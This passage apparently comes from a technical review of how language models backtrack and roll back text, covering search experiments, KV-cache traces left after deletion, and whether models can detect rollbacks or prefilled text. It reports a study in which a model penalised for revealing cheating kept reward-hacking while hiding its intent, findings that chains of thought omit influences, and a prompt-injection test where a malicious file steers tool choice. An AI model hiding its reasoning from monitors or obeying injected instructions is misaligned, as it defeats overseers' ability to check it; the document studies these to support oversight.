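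Both kinds of model were trained from scratch on Countdown and on hard Sudoku puzzles. The search model learned from records of a program that tries one option at a time and goes back when it reaches a dead end. The direct model learned from the same records with the failed branches removed. At test time, the search model could write up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model's result counted as correct if any of its attempts was right.

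Separate attempts did better than written-out search on Countdown at every level of computation, but written-out search did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the Countdown result partly to the search model's training data. The program that generated the data solved only 57% of the problems, and the model learned its search methods, including the inefficient ones. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help. The direct model, which was trained without examples of search, solved most problems within ten attempts.

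The search model also wrote more than it needed to. When Qin and colleagues trained a version on records that skipped one intermediate step, it solved 124 of 200 Countdown problems, compared with 102 for the original. They say the new version solved every problem the original did, but it missed 19 of those 102. Even so, with the shorter records, written-out search did about as well as separate attempts.

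The depth of the search seems to explain much of the difference between the games. A Countdown solution takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. A separate attempt has to get every choice right, whereas a search can keep the good early choices and change a later one. To test this, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown problems together, so that the model had to reach an intermediate number first. The advantage of separate attempts shrank, and in some cases search did better. Starting Sudoku with ten more cells filled in reduced search's advantage for the 38-million-parameter model but had no clear effect for a smaller one.

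This suggests that a partial rollback, which Qin and colleagues did not test, could do well on deep problems, since it also keeps good early choices while leaving the failures out of the context.

Their comparison also gives the direct model a perfect verifier without counting the compute for verification. That is reasonable for Countdown and Sudoku, where answers are easy to check. Without a verifier, choosing the most common Countdown answer was about as accurate as making a single attempt.

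Reinforcement learning removed the disadvantage of written-out search on Countdown but didn't give it a clear lead. Qin and colleagues trained both models further on problems they had already seen, rewarding correct answers. The search model, which had previously imitated its training records, then solved nearly 70% of the test problems, well above the original program's 57%. The direct model solved just over 40% on its first attempt, but these were problems it could already solve within 64 tries before this training. Its attempts also became so similar that extra ones added little. At larger budgets, the trained search model did about as well as the direct model had before reinforcement learning.

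The amount of backtracking in the training data used before reinforcement learning also matters. Cai and colleagues first trained models on worked solutions with a fixed number of written backtracks, then applied reinforcement learning. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on Countdown was 38.6% with no backtracks in the examples, 59.4% with one and 31.4% with three. On Sudoku it was 11.8% with none, 32.1% with five and 28.0% with ten. On an easier pattern puzzle, examples with no backtracks worked best, at 94.1%. These results fit the idea that deeper problems benefit more from written search, but some runs were unstable. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 28.9% of Sudoku puzzles after training with five backtracks, but none after training with one or ten.

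### An undo move

The models in these experiments were trained to backtrack. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave existing models an undo move without that training. Their test, Spatial-Gym, consists of 500 puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid from a start to an end. The path must satisfy rules, such as passing through certain points or separating squares of different colours. The model chooses one direction at a time. In one setting it can also retrace its path, which frees the squares it leaves. Humans solve 98% of the puzzles.

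| Model | Solved without undo | Solved with undo | Average moves without undo | Average moves with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.0% | 10.2% | 14.7 | 20.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11.4% | 9.6% | 14.8 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.0% | 11.2% | 18.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10.6% | 9.6% | 15.7 | 29.3 |
| R1 Distill 32B | 5.2% | 6.8% | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0% | 5.0% | 11.8 | 57.4 |
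| Qwen 3 0.6B | 2.7% | 3.8% | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| Magistral Small | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12.8 | 45.4 |

The four weakest models improved, and three of the four strongest got worse. With 500 puzzles, most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The drop for GPT-OSS 120B is unlikely to be due to chance, and the rise for Magistral Small is borderline.

Undo helped models reach the end of the path. R1 Distill reached it in 88% of puzzles with undo and 50% without. But a path that reaches the end can still break the puzzle's rules. GPT-OSS 120B solved fewer puzzles with undo, even though it reached the end more often.

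Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that the models used undo to shorten their paths instead of exploring other routes. A simple program that takes the shortest path and ignores most of the rules solves 6.4% of the puzzles. Behaving more like this program would help models that score below 6.4% and hurt those above it, because many solutions need a detour. This explanation fits the overall pattern, but it may not fully explain the largest fall, which was in GPT-OSS 120B. That model used undo the least of the eight, so the changed instructions may have affected it even when it did not go back.

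Forgetting may also have contributed. In a printed example from the version without undo, the model has to guess where its path began when it makes its second move, which suggests that it could not read its previous turn. If the same was true with undo, a model that took back a move would be given the same board as before, with only the step number changed and no record that the move had failed. Some runs did get stuck in loops of moving forward and back.

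Allowing undo roughly doubled the number of tokens the models wrote, so undo would look worse in a comparison with the number of tokens held equal. GPT-OSS 120B did best when it wrote the whole path in a single answer, solving 21.6% of the puzzles with far fewer tokens.

### What an overseer can read

Besides compute and accuracy, it matters to an overseer (a person or program that checks the model's work) whether a record of the model's false starts remains. In the 1,000-token example, appended correction leaves all five in the text, while rollback removes them all, so a record remains only if the program keeps a log.

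The number of failures can affect how far to trust the final answer. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also lets through 5% of wrong ones, and the program redraws until the verifier accepts. If the model is right with probability p on each attempt, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / [p + 0.05(1 − p)]

If the model gets a problem right half the time, 95% of its accepted answers are correct. If it gets a problem right 1% of the time, only 17% are. The accepted answers may look equally convincing, but the easier problem takes about 2 attempts on average and the harder one about 17, so an overseer who can see the number of attempts has a reason to doubt the harder problem's answer that isn't visible in the final text.

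A chain of thought shows more, which can help catch misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, had one model check another for cheating on coding tasks. The first model caught much more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and final output. However, when they penalised the second model in training for thoughts that revealed cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

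The record can also be incomplete without any such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Corrections in a chain of thought leave similar gaps in the record. The probe used by Ye and colleagues detected regret in models that kept writing without acknowledging a mistake. Stated confidence adds little information, since ordinary models stayed almost fully confident at the step where they went wrong. *Backtracking is Decorative* argues that models decide to change course before they write "Wait". If so, the word may come too late to show what prompted the change. Training for efficiency can remove more of the record. For example, Qin and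 colleagues improved their search model by teaching it to skip a written step. Users of commercial models usually see at most a summary of the chain of thought.

Rollback can leave as much evidence as chain of thought if the program copies tokens to a file the model never reads before deleting them. In the example, this means storing 1,000 extra tokens, which takes almost no space. The log would have to include the deleted text, the position the program returned to, what triggered the rollback, and any verifier's judgement. It would then show every rejected attempt without returning them to the model's context.

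A log of deleted text has the same limits as a chain of thought, because it may also leave out what influenced the model. It is still more reliable than the short lessons that some agents keep after a rollback, because an overseer needs the original text to find out whether the agent misunderstood why an attempt failed.

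## What remains in the model after tokens are removed

After a rollback, an ordinary transformer is usually in the same state as if it had never written the removed tokens, because of the way it fills its KV cache. The deleted tokens can still affect what the model writes if the method keeps text written after them, the model has a different kind of memory, or the program running the model stores information elsewhere.

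### Why a clean cut leaves nothing behind

Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers for every token. The next layer computes the token's key and value from that list. Let hᵢˡ stand for the numbers that layer l produces at position i. In a causal transformer, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so

hᵢˡ = F(h₁ˡ⁻¹, …, hᵢˡ⁻¹)

The input to the first layer, hᵢ⁰, depends only on token i and its position number, so the first layer's output at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. The second layer's output does too, because it uses only first-layer outputs from positions 1 to i, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. Later tokens therefore cannot change the keys and values stored for token i.

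If a program cuts the text back to position k, only the cache for x₁ … xₖ remains, and the next token again comes from p(y | x₁ … xₖ). In the earlier example, deleting "48" from "7 × 6 = 48" leaves the entries for "7 × 6 =", which the model computed before "48" appeared. The program also has to reset the position number, as Cundy and Ermon's program does after each backspace, so that the next token gets the right position.

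The argument depends on four conditions:

- Attention is causal.
- The model's weights do not change.
- The cut removes everything after position k.
- Nothing about the removed tokens is stored anywhere else.

The argument still holds when a program uses a verifier. If the program keeps resampling from the same prefix until an attempt passes, the attempts are independent. The accepted text then has the same distribution whether it was the first attempt or the fifth, so it contains no information about the rejected attempts.

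Attention is not causal within a block of a diffusion language model, and in DiffusionGemma even rejected candidates can influence the block until it is finished.

### Summaries that outlast the reasoning

When a program deletes a passage but keeps the text after it, information from the passage can survive in the later wording and in the cache. If the passage contained a password and the next sentence repeats it, the password remains in the text. The cache can also contain information that the remaining words do not, because the model computed the later tokens' keys and values while it could attend to the passage.

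Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the KV cache carries in *MEMENTO*. Their system, developed at Microsoft Research, has a model divide its chain of thought into blocks and write a short summary, or memento, after each one. The model can attend to the whole block while it writes the summary. The program then removes the block's entries from the cache and keeps the summary's. The model continues from the question and the summaries written so far.

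To teach models this format, Kontonis and colleagues took 228,000 existing chains of thought and had a language model rate each gap between sentences as a place to cut. An algorithm chose the cuts, and a language model summarized each block. In the first round, 28% of the summaries passed a quality check, and the rest often failed because they left out a formula or an intermediate value. After feedback, 92% passed. The average block had about 1,150 tokens and the average summary 194. Summaries also record rejected approaches, so after the program removes a failed attempt, the model can still read that it failed.

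They trained existing reasoning models on 31,000 of these examples, first with finished blocks in view and then with them hidden. This typically reduced the peak cache size to 35% to 47% of the usual. After training, Qwen3-32B solved 72.6% of the AIME 2026 problems, down from 75.2%.

PENCIL, by contrast, recomputes the cache entries of the result it keeps. Kontonis and colleagues tested recomputation in their own system by discarding the cache after each summary and having the model reread the question and the summaries without the blocks. This changed the summaries' keys and values but not their wording. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

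The drop of 15 points is too large to be chance, since even the smaller of the two runs included 240 attempts, but it probably overstates how much information was lost. The model had trained only with summaries whose entries came from reading the block, so it had no training with recomputed entries. A model trained with them, as PENCIL's models were, might show a smaller drop.

A second experiment tested directly for information about the deleted block. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a real chain of thought. They then trained a small network to predict each digit from the keys and values of a nearby summary. No passcode appeared in both the training and test data, so memorizing passcodes would not help the network on the test.

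| Summary examined | Digits predicted correctly, Qwen3-8B | Digits predicted correctly, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The one before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| The one for the passcode's own block | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| The next one, written after the program removed that block | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The summary of the block containing the passcode did not mention the passcode, but the summary's cache entries revealed most of the digits, compared with the 10% that guessing would get right. The next summary could not attend to that block, so the information must have reached it through the previous summary's entries.

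The indirect leak is real but weak. If the five predictions were independent, 26.7% accuracy per digit would recover the whole passcode about once in 740 tries, compared with once in 100,000 by guessing. Information that matters to the problem may carry over better than a random number, but this experiment did not test that.

The leak was almost absent in early layers and strongest in late ones, as a transformer's structure would suggest. A key or value in the first layer depends only on its own token, and each further layer can mix in more information from other tokens. Kontonis and colleagues found the same pattern in a four-layer model trained on artificial data. In that experiment, the network predicted 26.2% of the digits from the next summary and 21.4% from the one after that, and its accuracy was still above chance seven blocks later. The leak stayed about the same size during training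 while the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%, so it seems to come from the transformer's design and not from anything the model learned.

### Removing entries without removing their effect

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, separated the effect of deleting a record from that of recomputing what came after it. They gave models 600 short histories in which a fact changed. In one, the creator of the character Abe Sapien is Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics. A later update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. They hid the old record about Mignola, then asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records.

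In one version, the program left all later cache entries unchanged. In another, it deleted the hidden record's entries and moved the later ones up to close the gap. In the third, it kept every position the same but recomputed the later entries with the record hidden. The table shows what percentage of questions about the earlier facts the models answered correctly.

| Model | Record in view | Record hidden | Record removed, later entries moved | Record hidden, later entries recomputed |
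|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 44.8 |

Once the record was hidden, removing its own entries made almost no difference. Recomputing the later entries lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 points, so those entries had supplied much of the missing information. The visible text still contained the name of the correct answer in 520 of the 600 histories. The later entries mostly preserved the link between that name and the question.

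The same leftover information made the models less accurate on questions about the current facts. Recomputing raised accuracy on these questions from 84.2% to 95.7% for Qwen3-32B and from 86.3% to 93.7% for Qwen3-4B. Whether a trace is useful therefore depends on whether the deleted text is still relevant to the question.

### Cleaning up a contaminated suffix

Recomputing everything after a deleted passage is reliable but can take a lot of computation. Suppose a text consists of a prefix of P tokens, a passage of E tokens to erase, and a suffix of S tokens. Recomputing the suffix requires about

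S × P + S² / 2

attention calculations per layer and attention head. With a prefix of 1,000 tokens and a suffix of 10,000, that comes to about 60 million, even if the passage has only 100 tokens. After a rollback from the end of the text, S is zero, so there is nothing to recompute.

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids recomputing the suffix by replacing the cache entries of the erased passage with new ones that counteract the passage's influence on the suffix. The same formula, with E in place of S, gives the number of calculations, about 105,000 in this example. Parameters added to the model, equal to about 0.6% of its size, produce the replacement entries. The researchers trained these parameters so that the model would continue as if the passage had never been there.

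In one test, a long text contained two conflicting numbers, and the model was asked for the number after the earlier one had been erased. With KVEraser, the model almost always answered correctly for texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. As the texts grew longer across that range, KVEraser's processing time rose by 29.6%, while the time for full recomputation rose 17.6-fold.

In a harder test, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a file with malicious instructions to choose a particular wrong tool. They kept 100 cases in which the model chose the correct tool without the file and the attacker's tool with it. Then they tried several ways of erasing the file after the model had read it.

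| What the program did | Wrong tool chosen, out of 100 | Attacker's tool chosen, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the file's cache entries and moved the later ones up | 72 | 53 |
| Recomputed the first 15% of the text after the file | 58 | 44 |
| Recomputed the last 15% of the text | 45 | 36 |
| Kept the file but told the model to ignore it | 38 | 38 |
| Replaced the file's entries using KVEraser | 14 | 14 |

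The model still followed the attacker in more than half the cases after the program removed every cache entry for the file. KVEraser did much better, but the model chose the attacker's tool in all 14 of KVEraser's failures. Full recomputation was more accurate but took 10.7 times as long.

With KVEraser, the model also answered 94 of 822 questions incorrectly on long documents that contained a misleading passage, and about half of those wrong answers came from the passage KVEraser was meant to erase. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes the model's behaviour without restoring the cache exactly, because the entries for later tokens still reflect the erased text. That may be good enough for a stale search result, but it is a weaker guarantee than recomputation when the deleted text is an attack or a secret.

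### Exact deletion by design

Another approach changes the model so that later entries never depend on earlier text. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) presents such a model, SMem, which divides the context into blocks and encodes each block without access to the others. When SMem generates text, it attends to the current block and to the stored encodings of earlier ones. It combines information from different blocks only at this point, and never writes the result back into the stored encodings.

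Deleting a block therefore means deleting its encoding. Wang and Liu prove that, for any model weights, this leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded the block. The order of earlier additions and deletions makes no difference. In a test of 100 random orders, the memory and the outputs were bit-for-bit identical.

They also planted a fact in one block and measured how often the model could retrieve it. Before deletion, the model succeeded 3% to 82% of the time, depending on the setting. After deletion, it succeeded at most 0.3% of the time in all 40 settings, the same as if the fact had never been there.

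The guarantee covers only stored encodings. The remaining blocks keep their numbers, so a gap in the numbering can show where a block was. If a later block quotes the deleted one, the quotation remains. The model may also know the deleted information from training. In a separate test on small models, accuracy was about 60% with the evidence in memory and 36% after the program deleted every block containing it. The remaining accuracy came from the current block and the weights.

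SMem is also an experimental design that requires training a model from scratch. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Its predictions were about as good as those of a basic transformer of the same size. The smaller versions had roughly 8% higher perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than a transformer that uses rotary positions, a popular way of encoding word order.

### Models that overwrite their memory

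Many recent models replace some of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which do not keep a separate entry for each token. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, list Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash among these hybrids. A recurrent layer summarizes everything so far in a state of fixed size. In one common design, Mamba-2, token t changes the state S according to

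Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, makes older information fade, and vₜ kₜᵀ is a matrix computed from the token's value and key. As in a causal transformer, the state after token t depends only on tokens 1 to t. But the program has overwritten the earlier state, so unlike in a transformer, there are no separate entries to cut off.

A program that had kept vₜ, kₜ and αₜ could in principle reverse the update by subtracting the new term and dividing by αₜ, but each division also enlarges any rounding error. If α is 0.9 at every step, going back 100 tokens multiplies an error in the final state by about 38,000. Programs therefore need to save a copy of the state in order to restore it later.

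Serving software already has to handle this problem in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model rejects a token, the program deletes it and the rest of the draft, which is a short rollback. With attention layers, the program only has to move a pointer back to the end of the accepted text.

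For recurrent layers, the widely used program vLLM saves a copy of the state after every drafted token, then restores the copy from the last accepted token. This is exact but takes a lot of memory. In one Nemotron-3 model, a single recurrent layer's state is as large as an attention layer's cache for 8,000 tokens. *SpecLA* (2026) describes an alternative called token replay, which needs little storage but makes the model process the accepted tokens again.

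Liou and colleagues save a full state only occasionally and keep the inputs of the tokens since then, usually up to 16. The program can compute the model's output from the saved state and these inputs, so it can roll back by ignoring the most recent inputs. On two large models serving 512 requests at once, this method was about twice as fast as vLLM's speculative decoding.

That design suits the short rollbacks of speculative decoding. A longer rollback, such as the 40-token one in Hu and colleagues' safety system, would go back past the latest saved state. A program could handle this by also saving the state each time the guard model checks the text.

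If a program cut the text and the attention cache but left the recurrent state alone, the deleted tokens would still influence the model. Zhou and colleagues created a similar mismatch in Qwen3.8-27B by hiding a record from its attention layers while leaving its recurrent states unchanged. The hidden record contained a duration in hours, and a later record contained a new number with an instruction to use the earlier unit. Six of eight models gave fewer complete answers when the record was hidden, but Qwen3.8-27B still got all 60 right. The recurrent state may have supplied the unit, but the result is weak evidence for this because Llama-3.1-70B, which has no recurrent layers, did just as well.

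### Traces outside the model's context

A program can restore the cache perfectly and still treat the second attempt differently. If it deletes "48" and then bans it, the model computes the same probabilities as before, but the program can no longer choose "48". The first attempt now affects only the sampler, the part of the program that picks tokens. A penalty on repeated words would have a similar effect if the program still counted words it had deleted.

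The state of the random-number generator also differs after a failed attempt, because the generator has already produced some numbers. If the program restored that state along with the text, the model would write the same failed attempt again. The numbers contain no information about the deleted tokens, so they don't favour any particular continuation.

If an agent keeps a lesson n after a rollback, the removed tokens affect the next text more directly, because the model samples from p(y | x, n) instead of p(y | x). External actions that the program did not reverse can also affect later steps.

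### Changes to the weights

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a rollback during a conversation cannot change them. During training, deleted tokens can have a lasting effect.

In Cundy and Ermon's training method, a deleted token still affects the model's weights. Suppose the model writes "a", then "b", and then deletes "b". The text passes through three states: "a", "a b" and "a" again. The training loss includes a term for each state, so the weight update depends partly on "b", even though later tokens cannot attend to it.

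Reinforcement learning has a similar effect when it rewards a model for retracting harmful text. The reward depends on whether the retracted passage was harmful, so the passage affects the update even though it is not in the final answer. Bad tokens influence the weights even when a method excludes them from the loss, because the model learns what to write after them.

Such a trace is spread across the weights and affects all later conversations. One deleted token among millions of training examples will usually have a tiny effect, and it would be very hard to identify afterwards. A company could also create this kind of trace after deployment by training a new model on logs of deleted text.

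### What survives under each method

The table assumes that the program does not show the model a log of the deleted text.

| Method | What survives in the model's context or memory | What survives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback in a causal transformer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rollback with a ban list | Nothing | The banned tokens, in the sampler |
| Rollback in a hybrid model, recurrent state restored | Nothing | Nothing |
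| Rollback in a hybrid model, recurrent state not restored | The deleted tokens' effect on the state | Nothing |
| Rollback by an agent that keeps a lesson | The text of the lesson | Any outside actions that the program did not reverse |
| Appended correction | The whole failed attempt | The failed attempt, in the text the reader gets |
| Reset or retraction of unsafe text | The whole withdrawn text | Nothing in the final answer |
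| PENCIL | The result, with recomputed cache entries | Nothing |
| MEMENTO | The summary and its original cache entries | Nothing |
| Deletion from the middle, suffix recomputed | Anything the later wording reveals | Nothing |
| KVEraser | The later wording and a contaminated suffix, partly counteracted | Nothing |
| Deletion of a block in Wang and Liu's SMem | The later wording and a gap in the block numbers | Nothing |
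| Training on sequences with deletions | Nothing from those sequences in later contexts | A small effect on the weights |

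## Can a model tell that its text was rolled back?

The question combines three claims:

- A trace exists. Something in the context, the cache or the surrounding program differs from how it would be if the model had never written the removed tokens.
- The model's behaviour reflects the trace, so the trace changes what it writes next.
- The model can truthfully report that a rollback happened.

We need separate evidence that deleted text leaves a trace, that the model uses the trace, and that the model can report it. Kontonis and colleagues proved that a trace existed by training a small network to read a deleted passcode from the cache, but they did not show that the model would ever use the passcode or could name it.

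Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, require a model's statement about itself to be both accurate and caused by the thing it describes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. For a long stretch of training, the model acted on preferences that it could not describe. At an early point, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but its answers about how much weight it gave to features such as noise or price had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

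### What the kept text can reveal

After a clean rollback, a causal transformer is in the same state as if the text now in its context had come from a first attempt. It therefore assigns the same probabilities to answers to any question about how the text was produced. The only possible evidence of a rollback is the text itself, since some texts are more common after rollbacks than without them.

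Rejection sampling raises the probability of every valid text by a factor of exactly 1/Z, where Z is the chance that one attempt is valid. In the earlier two-token example, Z = 0.18, so the factor is about 5.6.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this factor. If one text in a hundred comes from a program that uses rejection sampling, a valid text has a 5.3% chance of coming from it. The chance that a rollback occurred is lower, about 4.4%, because 18% of that program's texts pass on the first attempt. The wording provides no further evidence, since the factor is the same for all valid texts. A model can use this evidence only if it can judge whether a text is valid.

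Several texts give stronger evidence than one. If four independent texts from the same source are all valid, the chance that the source uses rejection sampling rises from 1% to 91%. However, all four could also be valid because the tasks were easier than expected.

Banning a token leaves stronger evidence. Suppose the model gives its first choice a probability of 91.7%, a few ordinary alternatives 3.3% in total, and surprising tokens 5%. If a program rolls back the first choice and bans it, the share of surprising tokens rises to 60%. A surprising token is then 12 times likelier after a rollback than without one. With a prior of 1%, the probability of a rollback becomes

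0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 10.8%

So even a twelvefold factor leaves an 89% chance that the token was an ordinary unlucky draw. The factor is usually smaller. Banning a token of probability q makes every other token 1/(1 − q) times as likely. In the multiplication example, "48" has a probability of 60%, so finding "42" raises a 1% prior probability of a rollback to only 2.5%.

Greedy decoding is an exception. It always picks the most probable token, so any other token shows that something intervened. To use this evidence, the model would have to know that its decoding was greedy.

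Software built to detect machine-written text can also miss such evidence. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested 37 sampling configurations and found that changing only the penalty on repeated words could make leading detectors useless. The changed settings left distinctive statistical patterns that the detectors could not recognise.

### Text that someone else inserted

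The closest experiments use prefill, as the planted-error tests did. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie and blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, then inserted text favouring the other option.

Detection means the model answers "not me" when asked whether all its earlier text was its own. Resistance means its final choice differs from the inserted one. The table gives percentages for Claude Opus 4.5, which had to answer the authorship question without reasoning first.

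| Where the inserted text was | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted without being detected | Detected when the text imitated the model's usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34 | 11 | 25 | 6 |
| Start of the answer | 35 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| A complete earlier turn | 9 | 4 | 28 | 0 |

In this test, Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had written. Detection and resistance often occurred without each other, and the correlation between them across all the models was only 0.08. When another model reworded the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose almost fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended instead on whether the text contradicted the model's usual choice. A model can return to a stable preference without recognising that someone else wrote the opposing view, so resistance is evidence about its behaviour but provides little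 evidence about what it can report.

Opus 4.5 detected some of the text because of how the researchers inserted it. Under the most favourable instructions, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. But 97% of its explanations for detecting inserted reasoning mentioned an odd structure, mainly a visible thinking tag, which it rarely writes in casual answers and which a rollback would not leave.

The last column of the table shows the condition closest to resampled text in these experiments. Opus 4.5 wrote the original insertions after being told to argue for a given option. When it wrote new insertions with five of its ordinary answers as examples, detection almost disappeared. Resampled text would probably be even harder to detect, because the model draws it from its own distribution without imitating anything.

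Models also rarely mention inserted text unless someone asks. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each conversation and had 14 models continue from there. All the models mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of their replies. When asked to rate how suspicious turns were, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. Three GPT models did worse than chance. The original turns came from public datasets, not the models tested, so the test measured how well a model spots a turn that doesn't fit, not how well it recognises its own writing.

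Whenever a model wrote "the", *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. In all 19 open models tested, the tokens after a replacement became less predictable. The share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, depending on the model. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been replaced.

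Every model's behaviour therefore reflected the change, but almost none of the models reported its cause. The test may understate what models can report, because nobody asked them about the change and the program kept replacing words when they tried to explain it. Still, their explanations were often false. One model, which had "Rowboat" inserted into its answer about the days of the week, apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!".

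### How models recognise their own text

The uncertainty of a model's predictions can show whether it is reading its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then measured the entropy of each model's predictions as it read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had no chat training, did not show the effect.

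Part of the explanation seems to be an internal surprise signal, which tracks how improbable the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. When the researchers artificially increased this signal, the model's next predictions became less certain.

Resampled text would normally produce the low-entropy pattern because the model wrote it. The model also wrote the deleted attempt, so it cannot tell how many attempts there were by recognising its own writing. Banning a token could lead to a surprising replacement that makes the next predictions less certain, but drawing that replacement by chance on the first attempt would have the same effect.

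Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether models compare their text with an earlier plan. A chat model asked to "think of a food" tends to settle on one before it writes anything. The researchers started the model's answer for it with "Haggis is", which the same model had written when asked to describe haggis. These words raised the model's entropy when they conflicted with its plan, even though they were the model's own.

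To test whether explicit reports use this plan, the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50% chance that the start of its answer was prefilled. After the model answered a question, but before it gave a verdict, they replaced the KV cache entries for the user's question with entries from a paired question. They left the entries for the answer unchanged.

Replacing the entries could reverse the model's verdict in both directions. When the model had freely chosen a food, entries from the haggis question made it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subjects tested, though the best moment for the replacement varied. The reverse test used five subjects in which the model had correctly detected a prefill, with probabilities between 56% and 99%. Entries that matched the prefilled topic lowered the probability to 16% in one subject and below 1% in the other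 four.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare its answer with the stored plan only when it gives a verdict. The part of the change along the surprise and entropy signals had no effect on the verdict, and the rest had the full effect. A model apparently reports a prefill using different signals from those that make it more confident on its own text.

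A clean rollback keeps the entries for the question, including any plan stored there. If a program banned the planned food, the new answer would conflict with the plan. The model might then correctly report that something unusual had happened but mistake it for a prefill. If the program resampled the answer without banning anything, the new answer would usually fit the plan, leaving no conflict for the model to detect.

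### Intended and unintended words

An earlier experiment at Anthropic tested the same idea with single words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and in the next turn asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

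Lindsey then added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity on the original sentence, before the forced word. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, this made Claude Opus 4.1 call the word an accident significantly less often. Sometimes the model made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern after the forced word did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its stored activity from before the word, not only on whether the word suited the sentence.

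A related experiment in the same paper added a concept to the model's activity and asked whether the model detected it. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Researchers have since repeated this experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models can detect that something is unusual but often make up what it was. No one seems to have exactly replicated the test of intended words, though the cache-replacement experiment supports its main conclusion in a different model.

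In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then stopped the injection, so its effects remained only in the KV cache, and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. After the model read a document explaining how information in the cache could reach later tokens, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. Even without the document, a signal of the injection appeared in the model's later layers, then faded in the last few.

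This is the clearest case of a trace that a model can detect internally and still deny. It is also relevant to methods like MEMENTO that leave contaminated cache entries after a deletion. Those remnants may be much weaker than a deliberately added concept, so the 39.9% does not estimate how often a model would report them.

### No direct test so far

These experiments give only indirect evidence about rollback because they use prefills. A prefill is text that the model did not produce in that context, so the model can look for an unfamiliar style, an opinion it does not hold or a conflict with its plan. The text after a rollback is the model's own reply to the same prefix, and it may show none of these signs. A search of recent papers found no experiment that rolled back a model's own text, let the model continue, and then asked whether it could tell.

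Such an experiment would need to control for whether the text is valid. Suppose researchers mixed equal numbers of ordinary texts and rejection-sampled texts, with Z = 0.18. A model that called every valid text "rolled back" would be right about all the rejection-sampled texts and wrong about 18% of the ordinary ones. It would average 91% accuracy just by checking validity.

A better test would use only accepted texts and compare those that passed on the first attempt with those that needed more attempts. If the rollback is clean, the two groups have the same distribution for any given prefix, so no model could tell them apart better than chance. Better-than-chance accuracy would be evidence of a leak, such as a recurrent state that the program had failed to restore. Researchers could then deliberately introduce a ban, a leftover cache entry or a written lesson and measure how well the model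 detected each one.

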